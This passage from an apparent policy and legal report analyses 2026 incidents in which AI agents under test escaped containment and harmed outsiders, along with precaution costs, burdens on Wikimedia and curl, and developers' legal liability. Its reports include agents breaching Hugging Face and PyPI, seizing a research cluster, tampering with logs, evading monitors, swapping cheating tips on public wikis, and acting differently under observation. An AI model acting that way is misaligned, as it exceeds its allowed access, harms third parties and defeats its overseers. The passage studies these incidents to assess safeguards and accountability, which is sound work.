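The victims' losses are unknown, but we can calculate how large they would have to be for the Hand formula to require each precaution.

Suppose checking the practice networks before every test had cost Anthropic and its partner $100,000 over the period of the four incidents. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. The checks would then have been worthwhile if the average incident cost everyone involved more than $25,000 between them. That would pay three engineers for about two weeks at $100 an hour, and an organisation could easily need that much work to recover from an intrusion.

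Live monitoring is more expensive than checking the network and less certain to work. If it had cost $1 million and prevented two of the four incidents, it would have been worthwhile only if an average incident cost more than $500,000. This threshold is uncertain because four incidents are too few to establish how many to expect. If monitoring prevents half of incidents, the threshold would be about $2 million with one expected incident and $200,000 with ten. Unlike the argument for checking the network, the argument for live monitoring therefore depends heavily on losses that nobody has published.

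Monitoring might have paid for itself at OpenAI, even without counting Hugging Face's losses. If monitoring added 20% to the computing needed for tests, it would cost $1 million on $5 million worth of testing. OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing to search its logs. To break even, monitoring would have had to reduce the chance of such an incident by 25 percentage points if the search cost $4 million, or by about 7 points if it cost $15 million.

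Anthropic's own losses, which included several weeks of paused training, probably also exceeded the cost of checking a network connection. The theory of underinvestment can't fully explain why a developer would skip a precaution that was in its own interest. Anthropic and Irregular probably underestimated the risk. In the invented example from the earlier sections, a developer that believed an incident was a tenth as likely as it really was would spend nothing on containment, even if it had to pay for all the harm. Liability gives developers a reason to look for risks they have missed, but a rule requiring the check would work even if they expected to find nothing.

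### Assumptions and hindsight

These calculations assume that a precaution would have worked as well in the real incidents as it did in replays, and that it would not have spoiled the test. Three safeguards that each stop 80% of harmful runs would let through only 0.8% if they failed independently, but the same mistake can defeat more than one. When Anthropic tried one of its monitors on the record of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5's reasoning about a simulation misled the monitor too.

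Knowing what failed also makes the missing precaution look cheaper than it was. Before the incidents, a developer might have had 20 equally plausible weaknesses to check. Checking them all at $100,000 each would have cost $2 million, which preventing the four incidents would have justified only if they cost an average of at least $500,000. But the other checks might have prevented other incidents, so it is too harsh to weigh the full cost against these four alone.

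Anthropic's training of Mythos 5 shows how a precaution can look less worthwhile beforehand than in hindsight. Anthropic trained one version with exercises that taught the model to respect boundaries and another without them. Its safety tests showed only a small difference, and employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake. A court applying the Hand formula would have to judge the decision on the evidence Anthropic had at the time, which included some weak signs that the exercises made the model lazy.

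The failure to check the network is harder to excuse as a mistake that is clear only in hindsight. The check requires no special understanding of how agents behave, and it is an obvious precaution for a test designed to run offline. Anthropic accepts that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI had even more warning, because its staff had seen an agent reach the internet in May.

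### Checks by outsiders

Outside investigators can correct a developer's count, but usually only within limits the developer sets. Earlier accounts had suggested that one or two OpenAI agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, but METR and Redwood Research found that hundreds did. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13. That left out most of the earlier warnings and the following week, when agents gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

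METR has also reviewed Anthropic's assessment that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

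That review relied only on Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a later study of how much AI speeds up the company's research, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic has promised METR broader access for an investigation of the four break-ins, including records from outside the period when they occurred.

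Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, compares developers without needing access to their records. In December 2026 it launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

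OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's two models differ by 54.8 percentage points, while the best models from the three companies differ by at most 7.2, so knowing who developed a model is little help in predicting how often it cheats.

The ranking is also weak evidence of whose tests are safest for outsiders. It covers released models doing ordinary work, but the model mainly responsible for the largest known incident was an OpenAI research model that customers never used. Harm also depends on how many copies of an agent run and whether their environment is sealed, so an agent that rarely cheats may do more harm than one that cheats often.

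### Harm that the counts miss

Developers choose which records to search, and other companies have published much less than Anthropic. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, but gave no total. The Decoder reports that METR has also documented 44 cases of agents misbehaving in various ways. If such reports don't include the number of runs, a rise in them could mean either that agents are causing more trouble or that more people are looking.

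Even a thorough search can miss harm, partly because AI models do most of the reading. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) warns that both human reviewers and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting cheating, and so plants opportunities to cheat that software can detect automatically. Developers could similarly test their searches by adding records of known break-ins and counting how many the search finds. This would not help if an agent had altered the records, and Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with logs. Transcripts also show only what an agent did and what came back, so they may not reveal what an outsider later lost because of a leaked password.

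Reruns have a different weakness, which is that a model may behave differently if it suspects a test. If it behaves better, the rerun will underestimate the risk. In Anthropic's simulations, however, the suspicion seemed to make harm more likely, because the models treated the victims as unreal. Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary replies, but in 27% when Anthropic told it the reply was a private note.

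## Measurements of load on platforms and volunteers

An AI agent can take up strangers' time and money without breaking into anything, for example by requesting thousands of web pages, posting on a forum or sending a message that somebody has to read. Searches for break-ins, such as Anthropic's, miss most of these burdens, so the available measurements come mainly from the platforms and volunteers that deal with them. These measurements cover all kinds of AI activity, most of which appears to come from data gathering and customer use.

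### Traffic on non-profit websites

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, used 50% more bandwidth for multimedia downloads in early 2025 than in January 2024. Scraper bots accounted for 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic, according to *Mining the commons*. Human readers mostly request popular pages, and Wikimedia keeps copies of those ready. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which cost more to serve. The load has kept growing, and the foundation refers to "unprecedented increases in bot traffic" in its 2026–27 plan.

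Smaller hosts have less spare capacity. Semlab's *AI Scrapers vs Wikibase* reports that by the end of September 2025, a server that publishes structured research data was receiving about a million requests a day, or 12 a second. It had two virtual processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. The site's wiki software gives every past version of a page its own link, so a crawler that follows every link has an enormous number of pages to fetch. The server slowed down, requests timed out, and staff had to keep restarting it.

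Both cases look like data gathering, as do the visits counted by the analytics company 51Degrees. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reports the company's finding that visits from AI harvesting bots rose by more than 60% in a year. *AI Bots Keep Overloading Servers. Should Website Owners Keep Paying?* (Montti, 2026) gives a 300% rise, but for all automated traffic. Neither figure measures cost, because one complicated database query can use more computing power than thousands of simple page views.

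### The May outage at Wikidata

Automated traffic disrupted the Wikidata Query Service, which lets people search Wikimedia's database of facts, for almost 95 hours from May 7 to May 11, 2026. At the worst point, half of outside requests timed out, and six servers gave answers from data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

The engineers' log, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), explains why the problem lasted so long. On the Friday, the engineers limited the heaviest users they could find in a sample of one in every 128 requests across all Wikimedia projects, but the outage continued over the weekend. On Monday they examined the service's full logs and found a scraper that the sample had missed. When they restricted it, timeouts returned to their normal level.

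In October, Wikimedia announced that OpenAI's agents had crawled millions of its pages and sent hundreds of thousands of data queries, possibly contributing to the outage. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the foundation was also concerned about how much effort it took to uncover this.

The link to the outage is weak. Wikimedia has not said whether OpenAI's agents were the scraper that its engineers missed. Even 500,000 queries during the outage would average only about 1.5 a second, which would probably matter only if the queries were demanding. The service was already fragile. It depends on database software that its developers abandoned in 2018, and scrapers had taken it offline in January. Wikimedia's findings also do not establish whether the agents were being tested, being trained or collecting data.

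### Wikis that agents used as message boards

The clearest evidence of load from training and testing comes from much smaller sites. Over about two months, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, where they swapped tips on cheating and avoiding human monitors. Fortune (2026) reported that when moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents were working on a web research benchmark and that OpenAI had given them supposedly controlled web access. NDTV reports that OpenAI admitted its agents had written to "several internet sites".

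Researchers found similar activity on other sites, including a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, which agents edited almost 30 times. Agents also requested a single Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, according to Fortune (2026).

These numbers are small compared with ordinary crawling. DseWiki received about 250 agent edits a day, while Semlab's server received a million requests. But an edit can take a person minutes to review and undo, whereas a page request usually takes no human time. No one has published how many hours wiki moderators spent dealing with the edits.

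The investigation also relied on unpaid work. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteer researchers who kept finding new sites after the first report on DseWiki. By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity, according to Novaknown. OpenAI may send a notice even when it can't tell whether the data was public, so the total doesn't show how many organisations suffered a loss.

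### Vulnerability reports to open-source projects

AI has made it easy to find possible flaws in software, but people still have to check them. For open-source software, which anyone can use for free, a few maintainers often do this work. One heavily affected project is curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in everything from phones to cars. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, curl's founder, Stenberg (2025), writes that seven people handled the project's security reports in September 2025, and that assessing one took anywhere from hours to several days.

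| Date | Reports to curl | What curl did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3–4 a week | Paid rewards for confirmed vulnerabilities |
| January 2026 | Sharply up over the previous year | Ended the rewards |
| May–June 2026 | More than one a day | Announced that it would take no reports in July |
| October 2026 | About 10 a day for several days | Moved minor reports to a public list |

At first the problem was junk reports, some of which described functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened. The share of reports that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% to less than 5% in 2025. According to LWN, Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it, and those he banned could open new accounts. The project had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019, but it ended the rewards to remove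 the incentive to invent flaws.

The number of reports then fell briefly. From about March, curl began to receive long, detailed reports that were mostly accurate. By May they were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg was spending almost all his days on them, according to his post *The pressure* (daniel.haxx.se). A good report can take more time than a bad one, because someone has to confirm the flaw, write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish a warning. The high volume of reports resumed after the July break that Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. Reports peaked at 10 a day, according to *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026).

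The reports to curl come largely from outside researchers who run AI tools, so this load is mostly from customer use. Testing occasionally adds to such work, as when JFrog had to fix the flaws that OpenAI reported after its July incident, but curl's figures don't show how many reports began with testing.

In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs at all, and one report was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. At four hours each, the 45 reports would take one person more than a month of full-time work. However, curl had asked for the scan, a choice bystanders normally don't have. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) suggests that curl may reconsider taking part if the findings remain so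 trivial.

*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) lists 28 overloaded projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel. The slides also quote an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000. Reviewing only the 1,000 most serious would cost about $36,000, still more than 100 times the price of the scan. A company that scans its own software pays for the review too, but someone who scans curl and submits the results leaves that work to curl's maintainers.

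### Unwanted messages and uploads

On Christmas Day 2025, AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, gave its agents the goal of doing random acts of kindness. The programmer Rob Pike received a thank-you email that Willison traced to the experiment. According to AI Village's own summary in It's FOSS's *F*** You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails to well-known programmers and began designing an opt-in system after complaints.

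If each of 300 recipients had spent a minute on an email, they would have lost five hours in total, so the annoyance probably mattered more than the lost time. Sage was experimenting with other companies' models, which puts the case somewhere between testing and customer use. Wikipedia's volunteer editors banned another agent, which belonged to a private individual, so that case was customer use. According to Gizmodo, the editors also spent time trying to find out who was running it.

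Package registries have to screen uploads for malware. PyPI's automatic checks removed the malicious package that came from Anthropic's test. The registry needs those checks against criminals anyway, so one more bad package probably added little to its costs.

### Why hosts seldom recover the money

Most of these burdens are too small to sue over. At $100 an hour, a vulnerability report that takes four hours to process costs $400. Ten reports a day would cost $4,000 a day, but if each came from a different person, each claim would still be for only $400. A report made in good faith may not give the maintainers a claim at all.

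Hosts can also have difficulty identifying the sender. During an overload of the Wikidata service in November 2025, engineers saw no obviously abusive traffic with their usual tools and had to search the server logs, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025). Some crawlers disguise themselves as ordinary browsers. Even if a host can name the company, it may need the company's own records to tell whether the traffic came from a test, a crawler or a customer.

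Wikipedia and curl are free, so they can't raise prices when their costs go up. Wikimedia wrote in The Signpost (2025), "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not". Their main options are to raise more money from donors or sponsors, sell a related service, or do less for everyone. Stenberg and some colleagues sell support for curl, so companies that buy it help pay for handling the reports.

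### Defences and who pays for them

Blocking unwanted traffic also affects legitimate users. In January, an emergency block at Wikidata rejected someone whose program made only two requests an hour. Geneea, a company that keeps a synchronised copy of Wikidata, complained on Wikimedia Phabricator that Wikimedia had blocked its updates too, although its software identified itself as the rules require (*Wikidata updater from wikidata-query-rdf is blocked*).

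Some sites use a proof-of-work check, which makes a visitor's computer solve a small puzzle before a page loads. If the puzzle takes one second, a crawler that solves it for each of a million pages would use 278 hours of processor time, which would cost about $14 at 5 cents an hour. That is a trivial expense for an AI company, so the check works mainly against crawlers that can't run the puzzle at all. Human readers also have to wait, and those with old phones wait longer.

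Since October 26, the curl project has required people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where more volunteers can help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. Serious flaws stay private, but more than 90% of recent submissions weren't serious. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, encourages other projects to adopt similar policies. Curl also limits each contributor to two open code proposals at a time, whether or not they use AI.

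Stenberg rejected charging people to submit reports. International payments and refunds would create more work, and a fee might put off people who had found real flaws. The fee would, however, have made senders bear some of the cost of checking their reports.

### Benefits and payments

The reports also do a lot of good. Before curl ended its rewards, Stenberg already knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Of the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner, 41 identified real problems. Stenberg notes in his slides that the 271 vulnerabilities Firefox fixed in spring 2026 already existed. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) argues that dismissing real flaws because AI found them would leave curl's users exposed.

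Each report to curl seems to have modest value. As of May, the project had not published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023, and many of the new findings involve combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. A report can still be worthwhile overall but leave the maintainers worse off, because they do the work and billions of users share the benefit.

Scrapers can be useful too. The platform museum-digital, which hosts museum collections online, describes them as a free stress test because they expose slow pages. But a site's owner could run their own stress test at a quieter time and stop it if something broke.

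Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have agreed to pay Wikimedia for data access designed for heavy users. Wikimedia describes the service as a way for these users to support its infrastructure according to their use. *Mining the commons* accepts that charging for heavy AI traffic looks like common sense, but compares the deals to fencing off common land for private profit. The deals cover planned use of Wikimedia's data, so they are unlikely to compensate it for agents that stray onto its sites during a test.

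## Statutes and court filings: who is legally responsible today

If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers during a test, the company could bring several legal claims for compensation, but no court has yet decided whether any of them works against a developer. The laws that most clearly cover the cost of investigating a break-in were written with deliberate hackers in mind, so the company has to prove that the defendant meant to enter the computer or knew about the entry. Negligence requires proof of neither, but it often excludes purely financial losses, and most of the known losses from AI tests may be purely financial.

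### The federal hacking law

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which allows prosecutors to bring criminal charges and victims to sue. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that a victim who sues must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond what was authorised, and so obtained information. The victim must also have lost at least $5,000 within a year.

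The $5,000 threshold is easy to reach because the act counts the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring the system. Fifty hours of that work at $100 an hour is enough.

Intent is much harder to prove. In 1986, Congress changed the required state of mind for access from "knowingly" to "intentionally", and a Senate report explained that the access must have been the person's "conscious objective". OpenAI and Anthropic wanted their agents to break into practice machines, but neither seems to have wanted them to break into other people's machines. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes a consensus that the July incidents probably didn't violate the act, partly because no human decided to break in.

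In *AI Gone Rogue*, Ballard Spahr lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) see more risk for developers. They point to a provision on people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and "recklessly" cause damage. They argue that it could be reckless to switch off a hacking model's safeguards while leaving it some connection to the internet. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access must still be intentional, so a developer could be very reckless about containment without violating the provision.

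They also cite a 2021 case in which a court allowed a claim against Porsche over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car. But Porsche meant to send the update to its customers' cars, while the developers apparently didn't mean to send anything to their victims. Congress also barred civil claims under the act for negligently designed software, and a developer might argue that this covers a leaky sandbox.

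Prosecutors may still take an interest. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. Prosecutors still have to prove intent. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessment before they switch off a safeguard, because the record may help rebut a charge of recklessness. The same record could also hurt a company that wrote down a risk and then ignored it.

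### The Morris worm

The best-known precedent is an experiment from 1988, when Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers across the early internet. He wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in computer security and tried to make the program unobtrusive. Before installing itself, the program checked whether a computer already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would block it by making their computers falsely report having one, so he programmed it to install itself one time in seven even when a computer reported a copy.

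Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would check each computer for an existing copy, so copies piled up and machines at universities and military sites slowed down or crashed. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. A jury convicted Morris under the CFAA, and he received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

Morris appealed, arguing that he had not intended any damage. In 1991 the appeals court ruled that only the access had to be intentional. Cohen and colleagues think this supports a case against AI developers, since the worm also spread and did harm without further direction from its creator.

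The comparison is weak on the point that decided the appeal. Morris meant his program to enter strangers' computers and was wrong about how fast it would multiply, whereas Anthropic mistakenly believed its agents could not reach strangers' computers. If Morris had released the worm on a laboratory network that he thought was sealed, but that a colleague had mistakenly left connected to the internet, his position would have been similar to Anthropic's, and the court's reasoning would not have been enough to convict him.

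OpenAI's position is somewhat closer to Morris's. Its staff had seen an agent reach the internet in May and traced suspicious network scans to a hacking test in June. In many areas of law, someone who is practically certain that an act will have a result counts as intending that result. But before restarting the tests in July, OpenAI's engineers fixed the flaw they had found, so they could say they had expected the new tests to stay contained.

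### Who accesses a computer when an agent does

In August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled on a related question in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity's browser has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued, and in March a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The district court thought Amazon was likely to win because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

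The Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California and other western states, cancelled the order on August 4. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the court found that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The customer was therefore the one who accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity did not access them, because its servers only received screenshots from the customer's computer and sent back instructions. On September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

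The ruling may not help a developer whose agent escapes a test. In a test, no customer asked the agent to visit the site, and the agent's commands run on computers that the developer or its partner controls. If the agent is only a tool, the person using it is most likely the developer or the partner. A victim would still have to prove that one of them intended the access.

The decision is also narrow. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the question was new and that the court answered it only on the facts presented. One of those facts was that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). An agent that hacks for 30 hours without supervision is much less like a browser than the Assistant is. The judges also decided only whether Amazon was likely enough to win to justify a temporary order.

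An older Ninth Circuit ruling may be more useful to platforms. In 2016 the court held that a company lacked authorisation to keep accessing Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter, even though Facebook's users had shared their passwords with it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) gives the background. A platform that finds a developer's agents on its systems could send a similar letter. If the agents returned, the developer would find it harder to claim that the access was accidental.

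### California's computer crime law

Section 502 of California's Penal Code is broader than the CFAA in some respects. It applies to people who act knowingly, which is usually easier to prove than intent. It also covers those who cause someone else's computer "to be accessed" as well as those who access it themselves. An owner who sues can claim the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything, with no $5,000 minimum.

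Amazon also sued under section 502, and the Ninth Circuit rejected that claim for the same reason it rejected the federal one. The judges accepted that California may define access more broadly, but noted that a person still has to cause it. California courts don't have to follow a federal court's reading of state law.

It may also be hard to prove who knew what. Courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, but an AI agent isn't an employee. If the agent is only a tool, a court may find that it has no knowledge to attribute to the developer, even if its written reasoning describes the plan as hacking. The victim would then need evidence of what the developer's staff knew.

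Courts sometimes treat a person as knowing something if they were wilfully blind to it, which usually means they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. OpenAI's staff investigated the June alarm, which counts against wilful blindness. But they restarted the hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had taken control of the package server, before they understood the agents' messages to one another.

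### The defence that the AI acted alone

Under Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The section took effect in January 2026.

The section doesn't create a new kind of claim. The victim still has to prove a claim under some other law, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or was partly someone else's fault. In a negligence case, a developer couldn't escape liability by arguing that its agents chose the target themselves, but it could argue that its containment was reasonable.

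The effect under section 502 is less clear. A developer might argue that none of its employees knew about the access. A court would have to decide whether this is an ordinary denial of knowledge, which the new law allows, or a reworded version of the defence it forbids.

### Negligence and purely financial loss

Negligence law fits accidents better, because the victim only has to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, took too little care and so caused the victim's loss. The reports from OpenAI and Anthropic would help a victim show that they took too little care, because both companies have described warnings they missed or checks they failed to make.

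A bigger problem is the economic loss rule, which generally bars people from recovering purely financial losses from someone whose carelessness did not injure them or damage their property. In 2019, California's Supreme Court applied the rule to a long gas leak near Los Angeles that had led thousands of residents to move out temporarily. Local businesses sued the gas company for lost income, but the court rejected their claims, partly because it saw no sensible place to draw the line once it allowed such losses.

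A hacked company is harmed more directly than a shop that loses customers because of an accident. The company could argue that deleted records and compromised servers are damaged property, though courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property in such cases. This argument would be strongest for the company whose records Claude deleted, and weaker for a company that only had to replace copied passwords. The Hugging Face users who spent ten minutes replacing their access tokens would probably recover nothing, even if they sued as a group.

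The rule has exceptions for some special relationships, such as the one between a contractor renovating a building and a tenant whose business depends on the work, but a bystander usually has no relationship with the developer.

Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness, but courts have traditionally limited it to physical harm, and none has yet applied it to a hacking test.

### Trespass and contract

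Platforms harmed by heavy traffic may be able to sue for trespass to their computers. In 2000 a federal court ordered a price-comparison company to stop crawling eBay, although its requests, up to 100,000 a day, made up only about 1.5% of those eBay received. The judge worried that similar crawling by others would harm eBay's systems.

In 2003 California's Supreme Court limited such claims, ruling that Intel could not sue a former employee for trespass after he sent six mass emails to as many as 35,000 of its workers. The emails had not impaired Intel's computers, and the court did not count the time employees spent reading them as harm. By this standard, the overloading of Semlab's server would count as harm, but the hours curl's maintainers spend on vulnerability reports would not. Trespass also requires intentional interference, so it fits deliberate crawling better than an escaped test.

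Some victims could bring a contract claim instead. Rijo notes that Amazon can still use its terms of service to set rules for agents. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face at the time of the attack, so the attack may have breached terms OpenAI had accepted. A platform doesn't usually have to prove intent to win a contract claim, but the contract may limit the damages it can recover.

| Route | What the victim must prove about the developer | Can the victim recover the cost of investigating? |
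|---|---|---|
| CFAA | It intended the access | Yes, if losses reach $5,000 in a year |
| Penal Code 502 | It knowingly accessed the computer or caused the access | Yes, if the victim owns or leases the system or data |
| Negligence | It took too little care | Doubtful without damage to property |
| Trespass | It intended the interference | Only if the computer suffered or was likely to |
| Contract | It broke a term it had accepted | Depends on the contract |

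### LASST v. OpenAI

On September 29, 2026, the New York non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. The suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

LASST did not own any of the hacked computers, so it can't sue for damages under section 502. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties ask a court to stop an unlawful or unfair business practice, and argues that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful because it violated section 502. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports two versions of this argument: that the agents themselves "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and that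 OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access through actual knowledge or wilful blindness.

If California's courts agree with the Ninth Circuit that an agent is only a tool, the first version will probably fail. The second version depends on what OpenAI's staff understood before July 11. LASST alleges that agents had used a flaw in the package server to reach the internet by May 26 and took control of the server on June 26, more than a week before OpenAI shut it down.

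LASST also calls OpenAI's "insistence on externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" an unfair practice in itself, an argument that resembles the economic one. If a court accepted this argument, LASST might not need to prove that anyone knew about the break-in.

To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, LASST must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. It says its staff diverted "dozens of hours" from other projects to brief regulators and the public. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient loss for a medical association, if the work served the association's existing mission and wasn't preparation for the lawsuit. LASST's claim seems to fit, although OpenAI may dispute whether the briefings responded to a real threat to LASST's mission.

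LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. The order would add little to what the law already forbids, though OpenAI could face penalties for contempt if it disobeyed. It might also not cover the next accident, because a developer that doesn't know its agents have escaped isn't knowingly accessing anything. An order requiring OpenAI to check the network before every test would address the cause more directly.

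OpenAI called the attack a serious incident but the lawsuit "completely without merit".

### California v. OpenAI

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a broader lawsuit in the same court against OpenAI's main company and its foundation. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of violating the Unfair Competition Law by endangering the public and misleading people about its safety measures. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's argument that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

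A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or convenience of a whole community, usually something like pollution or a blocked road. California's courts have also applied nuisance law to commercial products. They ordered three companies to pay for removing lead paint hazards from old houses, after finding that the companies had promoted the paint while knowing it was dangerous. The case later settled for $305 million. Courts elsewhere have been more sceptical. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid award against Johnson & Johnson because it thought nuisance law should not cover the sale of products.

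The attack on Hugging Face harmed one company and some of its users, which is a narrow basis for a claim about the whole community. Bonta therefore also relies on what agents might do in future, including to critical infrastructure. That part of the case is about harm that hasn't happened, and OpenAI can point to the safeguards it has added since July.

Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports that Bonta described the attack as one of 80 known incidents involving "loss of control". It adds that the Guardian's report of his remarks didn't identify the 80 incidents. Some may never have affected an outsider. Without a list of the incidents or the number of tests run, the figure is weak evidence of how often tests cause harm.

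The state is asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the practices the state considers illegal. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of the 80 incidents were one violation, the maximum would be $200,000. If each of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions in the Hugging Face attack were a violation, it would be $44 million. If the court counted one violation for each of a million Californians who had read misleading statements about safety, it would be $2.5 billion. The penalties go to public funds, so Hugging Face would receive none of them.

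In a reply quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. The company also pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. Other developers' incidents may help OpenAI argue that it followed common practice, but they don't show that it took enough care, because a whole industry can be careless.

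The two sides also disagree about how well OpenAI has cooperated. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Both this case and LASST's are at an early stage.

### Other suits and investigations

Plaintiffs in several other cases want to slow or stop AI development rather than obtain compensation. The day before LASST sued, Florida's attorney general asked a court to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing its technology further. On November 12, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal, they want to block further development of the most advanced models, and rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on the companies' own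 warnings about danger to humanity.

These plaintiffs ask for a lot on the basis of a few incidents. An order to stop development would prevent testing accidents, but it would also end tests that protect outsiders. A court that found a developer's containment inadequate could order better containment instead.

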